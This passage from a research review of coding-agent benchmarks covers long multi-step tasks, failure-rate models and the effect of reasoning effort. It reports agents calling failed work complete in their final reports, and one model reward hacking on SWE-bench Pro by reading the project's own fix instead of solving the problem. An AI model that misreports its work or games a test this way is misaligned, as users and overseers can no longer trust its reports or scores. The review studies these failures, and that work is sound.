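All these benchmarks end when the agent submits its program, but in real projects someone then asks for changes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests about the same codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter in Java for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then updates it, version by version, to 5.5. Every request after the first starts from the code the agent left behind. The agent has two to four hours for each request, and 16 hours in total for the median task. After each request, hidden tests check the new requirements and usually the earlier ones too.

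A task counts as solved only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest solve rate, at 18.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.8% and two models at 10.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9%. Because there are only 69 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, from 11.6% to 25.7%, and its lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance. For 38 of the tasks, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts. These are recent models running at the highest reasoning effort their harnesses support, so outdated technology doesn't explain the low scores.

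Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps, about three times its rate on whole tasks. Some of this gap is because a task counts as passed only if every step passes, and some may be because early mistakes spoil later work. Letting agents start each step from correct code would separate the two effects, but Zeng and colleagues haven't yet done this. Even during the first fifth of a task, only 54.7% of Opus 5.5's runs had passed every step so far. The first step can be very large, since many tasks begin with an empty folder and a request for a complete system. For example, the reference solution for the first version of a PHP interpreter has about 37,000 lines.

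The agents rarely failed for lack of time. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 52%, the agent described the work as complete in its final report and named no problem. In another 26%, the agent listed failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

The agents' reports reveal little about whether a step is actually complete. When an agent declared a step complete without reservation, the hidden tests still rejected it 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative. The tests rejected 26% of the steps it declared complete without reservation, compared with 43% of all its steps. Zeng and colleagues note that their runs can't show whether a larger budget would help, because the failing agents seldom used all of the budget they had.

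### Applications that mostly work

Most people who ask an agent for an application do not have a specification as exact as the definition of Lua. ViBench, a benchmark from the investment firm Georgian and the programming company Replit, is closer to their situation. *Partial Routing* (2026) explains that the benchmark's application descriptions come from anonymised records of how people use Replit. An AI agent tests each finished application by following written test plans in a browser, as a user would. Georgian's *Vibe Check* reports that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of ViBench's tasks across 24 applications, and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%.

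The ViBench applications are small jobs for an agent. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports that, in tests of one harness, building and grading took an average of 34 minutes and cost $10.47. So a high score on ViBench isn't evidence that agents can finish projects that run for days.

A product can pass most of its tests and still not work, as when an online shop passes every test plan except the one for payments. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of web interfaces, scores individual tasks and whole applications separately. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task score, 90.5%, but only 55.7% of its applications were successful, and two other models did better on that measure. When a model tried the same application three times, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in almost half the cases.

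A project that passes 90% of its tests may need another hour of work or a new design, so the solve rate is a better guide to what agents can finish than the percentage of tests passed.

### Why some projects get finished

Gotree suggests that an agent can complete weeks of work if it can check exactly whether it has reached the goal. The four kinds of task in Multi-step SWE allow a rough test of this idea. The solve rates below combine all nine models.

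| Kind of task | Main standard available to the agent | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a library faster | The slow library, whose output must stay the same | 15.0% |
| Move an application to newer technology | The old application, whose behaviour must stay the same | 13.9% |
| Add the features of later releases | A written description of each release | 5.1% |
| Follow a standard through its versions | A written specification, usually with sample tests | 2.9% |

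Agents did roughly three to five times as well on tasks where they had a working original to compare with. But they also started those tasks with somebody else's working code, whereas in the last row they started with none, so they may have done better simply because there was less to build.

Comparisons between runs on the same step avoid this problem. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In a task on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run set up an independent test suite called BoGo and fixed the faults it revealed. A failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested its code only against one other TLS program. In another task, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade to a component that changed how the application responded to some requests. One agent compared its version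 with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other didn't make this comparison, and its run failed. These are selected cases, and the first involves two different models, but they are consistent with the contrast between MirrorCode and ProgramBench.

Tests that the agent writes seem to be much less useful. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that agents ran tests on 97% of requests. Work that had just passed such a run still failed the hidden requirements 8.3% of the time, hardly less than the 8.6% for all work. An agent that misreads a request will usually write tests with the same misreading. Public tests can have gaps too. On a web-page layout task, a Claude Fable 5.1 run passed all the public tests but then failed because it miscalculated the size of certain elements. There were 2 public tests for that kind of layout and 22 hidden ones.

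An exact check is not enough by itself. Agents working on the large MirrorCode programs had the original program, a set of tests and a very large budget, and still failed. Many SWE-Marathon tasks also have exact standards, including one whose hidden tests compare the agent's program with an existing program in 68,186 cases. An exact standard can even make success harder if only the evaluator has access to it, because it catches small errors that the agent had no good way to find. Agents in ProgramBench are in roughly this position, since they can query the original program but don't know which of its many behaviours the tests will cover.

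It is also hard to know how agents would do on a project of several weeks with no exact standard to check the work against, because researchers mostly choose tasks that a program can score. The agent that rebuilt gotree had a finished copy of the program to consult, but a customer who wants new software has no such copy to provide.

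## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent can fail at any stage of a task, so a task with many stages would be harder to complete than one with few, even if the individual stages were no harder.

In the simplest model, a task has n stages, the agent passes each with probability p, the stages are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. Keeping success at or above some level s requires p^n ≥ s. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(p) is negative, gives the longest such task:

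n ≤ log(s) / log(p)

An agent that passes 90% of stages has at least an even chance of finishing a task of up to 6 stages. At a 99% pass rate, the maximum rises to 68 stages, and at 99.9% to 692.

When p is close to 1, −log(p) is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − p. The longest task the agent has an even chance of finishing is then about 0.69/(1 − p) stages, so halving the failure rate doubles that length. Raising the success rate per stage from 90% to 91% adds only one stage, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases the length from 34 stages to 68. An agent's time horizon could therefore double while its scores on short tasks barely change.

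Peng and colleagues recommend p^n as a baseline for comparison, not as a description of how agents behave, because it makes strong assumptions. For example, it ignores agents' ability to recover from failures. Suppose an agent passes a stage 90% of the time and gets one more try whenever a test detects a failure. If the test detects every failure, the success rate per stage rises to 99% and the limit rises from 6 stages to 68. If the test detects only half of them, the success rate rises to 94.5% and the limit to 12 stages.

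The assumption that steps succeed independently can also fail, as it does in Multi-step SWE. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps, and every task has at least five, so the formula predicts that the model would complete at most 6% of tasks, a third of the actual rate. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that passes nearly every step of easy tasks but few steps of hard ones has a mediocre average per step, yet still finishes the easy tasks.

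### A constant risk of failure

Most tasks don't come divided into stages. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. The probability of completing a task of length t is

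S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice: with an even chance on Monday's work and an even chance on Tuesday's, it has only one chance in four of completing both.

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T × log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 0.322T, where T is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T, or 10 minutes.

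Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the curve predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

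The assumption of a constant risk of failure also fits some later models poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates for that model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant risk would put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half.

### A risk that seems to fall

One more number, k, lets the risk change as the work proceeds:

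S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Statisticians call this a Weibull curve. The hazard rate, the risk that an agent that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment, is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as before. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. Solving (1.5/12)^k = 0.322 gives k of about 0.55, so the hazard ten hours into a task would be about a third of what it was after one hour. The table shows the resulting success predictions. Its last row uses METR's logistic curve, drawn through the same two horizons.

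| Model | 10-minute task | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 99% | 92% | 50% | 6% |
| Falling risk (k = 0.55) | 93% | 80% | 50% | 23% |
| METR's curve | 95% | 80% | 50% | 28% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means higher predicted success on very long tasks but lower predicted success on short ones. The estimate of k depends on the 80% horizon, which is uncertain. METR thinks its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. An 80% horizon of 1.8 hours would raise k to 0.60 and lower predicted success on 48-hour tasks to 20%.

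Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter, k, below 1 for every model, which means the risk of failing at any given moment falls as a task goes on. State-of-the-art models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. Larger models had a lower risk of failure overall, but their k was no lower. Hamilton suggests that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, perhaps because they are better at correcting their errors, while models keep failing at a higher background rate.

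This changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better. Claude Opus 4.5's result still puzzled him. Because its two horizons were far apart, he had expected a k close to the human value (the two horizons alone imply about 0.48), but Hamilton's fit to all its results gave a k like that of other agents. Ord thinks the data for any one model may just be too noisy.

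Ord also warns that nobody knows the 99% horizons. The Weibull curve gives horizons a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, yet the two fit the data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

The idea that agents become less likely to fail as they work has a more basic problem. Ord and Hamilton compared short tasks with long ones, and did not follow the risk through a single task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 20%. Average success is then 51% on 10-hour tasks and 41% on 20-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, it would have dropped from 51% to 26%. Anyone who fitted a curve to the averages would conclude that the risk falls during a task, although it is constant in every task. Ord had raised this possibility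 in a footnote in 2025.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can be produced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant risks, or by one in which the risk rises during every task. The horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both meet this condition, so their curves alone can't show whether the risk of failure rises during a task.

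Repeated runs on the same task can help show whether tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, because if they do, runs on one task will tend to succeed or fail together. In Zhao's model, four runs on a task of length t are as likely to all succeed as one run on a task 4^(1/k) times as long, where k is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and above 1 if it rises as the agent works. With a constant risk, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the 50% horizon, the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found a smaller gap, a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean that the risk rises, the opposite of Hamilton's reading of the same kind of data.

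Even this conclusion rests on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. Asking for twice as many steps always made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to consult.

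An artificial task may not resemble software engineering, but the result casts doubt on any reading of k as a fact about what happens during a run. The 23% in the table could still be a fair prediction for a similar mix of 48-hour tasks, but it is not a reason to trust an agent more once it has been working for ten hours.

### Comparing a whole task with its stages

Long tasks may have lower success rates because more stages have to succeed, because the stages are harder, or because an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder. Testing the stages separately is a more direct way to investigate these causes. Peng and colleagues propose measuring how much of the decline the success rates of the individual stages don't explain, which they call the horizon residual.

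Their example is an agent that has to make four repairs. Tested on each repair separately, from a prepared starting point, it succeeds 80% of the time. If nothing else goes wrong, it should complete all four with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. Suppose it actually does so 10% of the time. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate:

log(0.41/0.10) = 1.41

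A residual of zero would mean that the stages fully account for the result. Here the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the stages predict. The residual can also be negative, for instance if what an agent learns about the code during the first repair helps with the other repairs.

Measuring the residual takes many runs. With 100 runs of each repair and 100 of the whole task, Peng and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from twofold to nearly eightfold. Most of this uncertainty comes from the whole task, which the agent would complete only about ten times. The residual would be close to useless for a project that agents almost never finish.

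A positive residual also doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have damaged the code, lost track of the goal or been distracted by a long record of its own commands. Researchers can calculate a separate residual for each stage, but a shortfall at the third repair may come from a mistake in the first. The prediction will also be too high if the prepared starting points reveal how the work divides into stages, which an agent doing the whole job would have to work out for itself, or if the four separate runs have a larger total budget than the one long run.

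### Starting from the agent's own code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It groups 304 real bug reports from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, almost all with three bugs. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code in which the project's own programmers had correctly fixed all the earlier bugs in the chain. In another, it started from the code as its own earlier fixes had left it.

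Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. All 21 combinations of model and method did worse with their own code. The figures for GPT-5.5, averaged over the three methods, show where the loss occurs.

| Bug in the chain | From correct code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
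| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The later bugs are not harder in themselves. From correct code, GPT-5.5 actually did better on them.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs, all from agents that kept their full history in context. In 318 of them, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. They attribute all 318 to the agent's earlier edits, but some must be due to chance, since an agent that fixes a bug on only some attempts will occasionally succeed when starting from correct code and fail when starting from its own edited code.

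Most of the damage that Jin and colleagues could trace came from agents changing too little. In a chain from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the programmers changed five files to fix one bug. The agent changed only the two files mentioned in the bug report, and a later test failed because it relied on the other changes. It is debatable whether this was a mistake. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports, though they think this affects only a small portion of failures.

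The success rate for whole chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Taking 20.0% as the prediction gives a horizon residual of only about 0.16. This is probably because an agent can complete a chain only if all its earlier fixes passed their tests, and code that has passed those tests is nearly as good a starting point as the programmers' own. If so, the large losses fall mostly on chains in which the agent has already failed to fix a bug. This suggests that an engineer who repaired each failed fix before giving the agent the next bug would avoid much of the loss. However, these chains contain only three bugs, and faults that the tests missed may matter more in a chain of thirty.

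*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences of tasks. It divided the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality, and recorded which milestones depend on which. An agent works through a project's milestones on a single copy of the code and can start each one only after submitting the milestones it depends on. An AI model wrote the requirements from the programmers' code, and people checked them.

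Agents scored above 80% when they did each milestone separately, starting from correct code. When they worked continuously, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% on continuous work. No combination of model and harness fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones, and the completed ones were mostly early.

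The way Deng and colleagues calculate these scores, which are not success rates, makes the fall look steeper. Each score combines recall, the share of the new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, roughly the share of the tests it affects that it fixes rather than breaks. The average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones, and one careless change to a widely used function could break 100 of the existing tests. An agent that did this but passed all 17 new tests would have perfect recall and a precision of 15%, for a score of 26%.

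Even so, as a project went on, the running total for recall kept rising almost steadily while the one for precision levelled off, a difference that a single success rate would not show. The agents could still add features late in a project, but they increasingly broke existing ones or failed to repair what they had broken. The models tested are now several releases old, and newer ones may make these mistakes less often.

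### Code that becomes harder to extend

Code can pass every test and still be a poor basis for the next change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code and not just its text, add automatic corrections, and finally support three more languages. An agent that designs the first version only for Python will have a lot to rewrite. The agent starts each checkpoint with its existing code but no record of the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

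None of the 15 models in the original study completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, including the tests from earlier checkpoints. The best result has since risen only slightly, to 16.33%, on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which includes models up to GPT-6 Astra. That is 32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5.

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much complexity is concentrated in a few functions. Each function's weight is its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's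 main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, as the model kept adding near-identical branches where a small helper function would have been enough.

On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion also rose in 53% of those projects, so the problem is not unique to agents. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion rose about five times as fast in the agents' code, but they compare checkpoints with commits (saved changes to a project). A checkpoint adds a substantial feature, whereas a commit may change a few lines, so the real difference is probably smaller.

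So far there is good evidence that agents' code decays but little that the decay makes them fail at later checkpoints, and one of the study's experiments suggests that it doesn't. A prompt that told agents to avoid specific bad habits cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the same prompt, GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote much cleaner code but passed exactly as many checkpoints as before. The extra instruction may have distracted the models from the task, or three to eight checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to cause failures.

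### Why better models don't show which improvement mattered

All these comparisons keep the model the same and change its circumstances. Most evidence of progress instead comes from giving the same tasks to a new model, which may reason better, handle long context better, check its work better and know more about programming, all at once.

Comparing models with different context windows can be misleading. In ChainSWE, Claude Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.7 had one of a million. With their full history in context and their own earlier edits in the code, Opus 4.5 fixed 43.0% of bugs and Opus 4.7 fixed 40.5%. The larger window may still have helped, since some other difference between the models could have cancelled out its benefit.

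To isolate the effect of one improvement, an experiment must vary it and hold the others fixed. Jin and colleagues did this for context. When agents kept their full history, working from their own code lowered their success by 33% relative to working from correct code. When the harness summarised the history beyond 50,000 tokens, the drop was 40%. Letting agents keep the conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9% against 36.5%), although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. *No Reset* (2026) instead continues the conversation from task to task but returns the code to a correct state each time, which separates the effect of a long history from the effect of damaged code. Sinha and colleagues altered the history itself by planting errors in a model's record of its own answers.

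On the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at two reasoning-effort settings in the same version of the same harness. It passed 14.29% of checkpoints at medium effort, for $0.99 per checkpoint, and 12.76% at a much higher setting, for $4.17. GPT-6 Sol also did slightly worse at the higher setting. The differences are only three or four checkpoints out of 196, so they could easily be chance. Still, the results make it hard to argue that more reasoning alone would greatly improve agents' results on this benchmark.

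Researchers can also change only the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on SWE-Milestone in OpenHands, an open-source harness, than in Claude Code (38.0% against 36.3%), but it fully completed fewer milestones (8.5% against 11.6%). Which harness is better therefore depends on the measure.

Experiments of this kind also have a weakness, because the value of one improvement can depend on the others. In the earlier example of an agent that passes 90% of stages, a test that catches every failure raised the limit from 6 stages to 68, assuming the agent's second try is as good as its first. If the second try succeeded only one time in ten, because the agent could see that its work was wrong but not why, the same test would raise the limit only to 7 stages.

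## How much better reasoning helps

Developers can improve a model's reasoning through training, and users can improve it by raising the effort setting and paying for more reasoning on each task. The forecast covers both methods, but they have different costs, and the evidence about them comes from different experiments.

Developers train models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems or programs with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, which Wang, An and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Cost of Failure*, each attempt receives

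advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose 3 of 10 attempts at a problem pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. Each pass then has an advantage of about 1.5 and each failure has one of about −0.65. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed attempts. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in a run of a thousand steps, the advantage doesn't show which steps were good.

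Extra reasoning at the time of use leaves the model unchanged, and the user pays for the additional tokens every time. The two kinds are hard to separate completely, because developers also use training to create the effort settings. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that training for the Kimi K3 model penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, while training for another model, Inkling, penalised each token and varied the effort value. Such training does not guarantee that a model will do better on a particular task at a higher setting.

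In the earlier example of an online shop that lets customers save several addresses, an agent that thinks before it edits the database schema might plan better by noticing that old orders need their own copy of the address. It might write the storage code more accurately by working through an unusual case before saving the file. When a test fails, it might work out why before changing anything. Training can strengthen these habits, since attempts with a sound plan or a successful recovery are more likely to pass. Even small gains in accuracy per step would matter, because they compound over a long task.

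### A test of execution alone

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a long task without having to plan or use outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. If the total was 40 and the next word had the value −15, the right answer was 25.

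Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without thinking, even the best of the open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models lasted longer. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the runs went on, which a constant risk of error per turn can't explain.

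Accuracy might have fallen because the history became too long, or because mistakes in it caused more mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as errors increased. Larger models therefore seem to avoid most of the loss of accuracy from length, at least over 100 turns, but not the loss from errors.

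Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. In their account, language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The reason is less clear. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than just a likely continuation. The setup also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so each new turn may have depended less on the old ones. Generating more tokens doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because models that wrote out their working only when instructed to still did worse after a history with errors. Telling models to recheck their totals didn't help much either. Gemma 3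 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four words when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the version trained to think, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Using a similar number of tokens to generate several short answers and take a majority vote helped much less than thinking did.

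Any current coding agent would add the numbers with a short program, so these results matter mainly for steps that an agent can't hand to a program, such as keeping track of which parts of a design it has already changed. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that whether a step in such a run was correct is often a matter of judgement.

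### Later work on errors in the history

Wang and colleagues measured how failed actions affect later success in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused the Qwen3-8B model partway through a task, inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, and let it continue without changing its surroundings or the number of actions it had left. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but neutral text of the same length lowered it by almost 6. Across all the comparisons, errors lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

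Failed actions in the history reduce the model's success rate far less than the raw figures suggest. In ordinary runs, the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when the history contained no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of the history. Most of that gap probably exists because hard tasks cause both failed actions and unsuccessful runs.

Some errors persist even when they do not lead to new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, numbered each record in a long ledger and made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. But when Serval raised one number in the model's history by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before every record corrected the count within two steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar problem in data analysis,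 where an agent picks the wrong column early and reuses it in later steps as if it were correct.

The kind of error matters too. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. In program repair, however, an error message made the models slightly less likely to write the failing code again. Coding may therefore be less prone to this problem than most tasks, since its error messages often contain information an agent can use.

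A harness that deletes mistakes from an agent's history can make the agent do worse if the effects of those mistakes remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model took over a task in which another agent had already saved a wrong value. A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of remaining items the model got right to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Rewriting the history as if the earlier agent had saved the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. In a coding task, the faulty line would still be in the file, and an agent with no record of the fault would have less reason to look for it.

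Wang and colleagues, Serval, and Pakhomov and colleagues did not compare different amounts of thinking, so the evidence that thinking protects a model from its own errors still comes mainly from Qwen3 models doing sums.

### More effort from the same model

Changing only a model's effort setting separates the effect of reasoning from the effects of training and knowledge, which stay the same. Sun and colleagues tested eight models this way on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks. Higher effort helped fairly reliably on the exams. On the 2026 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, seven of the eight models scored higher at their top setting than at their lowest reasoning setting.

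The results for agents were less regular. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 at low effort, 76 at high and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high it solved five tasks it had failed at high, but failed eight it had solved. Each task was run only once, so chance could easily produce a net loss of three. The tasks also have time limits, and longer thinking uses up that time. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, six of the eight models improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved most, from 44 tasks to 63.

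Sun and colleagues also had an AI model label the steps in samples of runs, and found that agents checked their own work more at the highest effort setting than at the lowest. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real codebases, this held for all eight models, whether they solved a task at both settings or failed it at both. The extra checking often left the result unchanged, and sometimes the agent checked the wrong thing. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one Terminal-Bench task at low effort. At the highest effort, it reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the official test rejected the answer.

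Higher reasoning effort cost more even on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting. The average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, and the number of model calls nearly doubled.

### Looking up the answer in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's original software environment made the benefit of more reasoning effort look much larger because it includes each project's full history, which contains the programmers' own fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. At the higher setting, it was often reward hacking by finding the answer instead of solving the problem.

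Sun and colleagues removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the same 44 tasks again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its low-effort score in the rerun. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning setting with its highest. GLM-5.2's lowest setting is called "high".

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
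|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% | 70.5% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% | 65.9% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

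Going from the lowest setting to the highest added an average of 26 percentage points across the eight models in the original environment, but only 8 in the corrected one. Inkling alone accounted for nearly half of that 8-point gain. In the corrected environment, five models improved, one didn't change and two got worse.

Each model attempted each task only once at each setting, so these figures are rough. The 95% interval for a score of 59.1% runs from 44% to 72%. The corrected test may also be slightly unfair to high effort. Sun and colleagues followed the benchmark's rule that a correct solution counts as a failure if the run costs more than $5, and high-effort runs are more likely to exceed that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol also still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort, now without success, so it spent some of the extra effort on searches that couldn't work.

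Results from a larger set of repeated runs are more favourable. Sun and colleagues reanalysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long engineering tasks with four runs per task at each setting. Its creators describe the tasks as original, so agents presumably can't find a published fix. The table shows the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds.

| Model | Two attempts at low effort | Low, then extra-high | Two attempts at extra-high |
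|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |

All four models did much better at extra-high effort, and Luna went from failing almost all the tasks to solving most of them. But the last increase in effort, from high to extra-high, seems to add little. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once in four runs at high effort, and 85 at extra-high.

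### Hard repairs and whole games

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Weinberger and Hozez of the company PointFive compared effort settings for two Claude models running in Claude Code. They used 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a reference solution that changes at least two files and 40 lines.

| Model | Low | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
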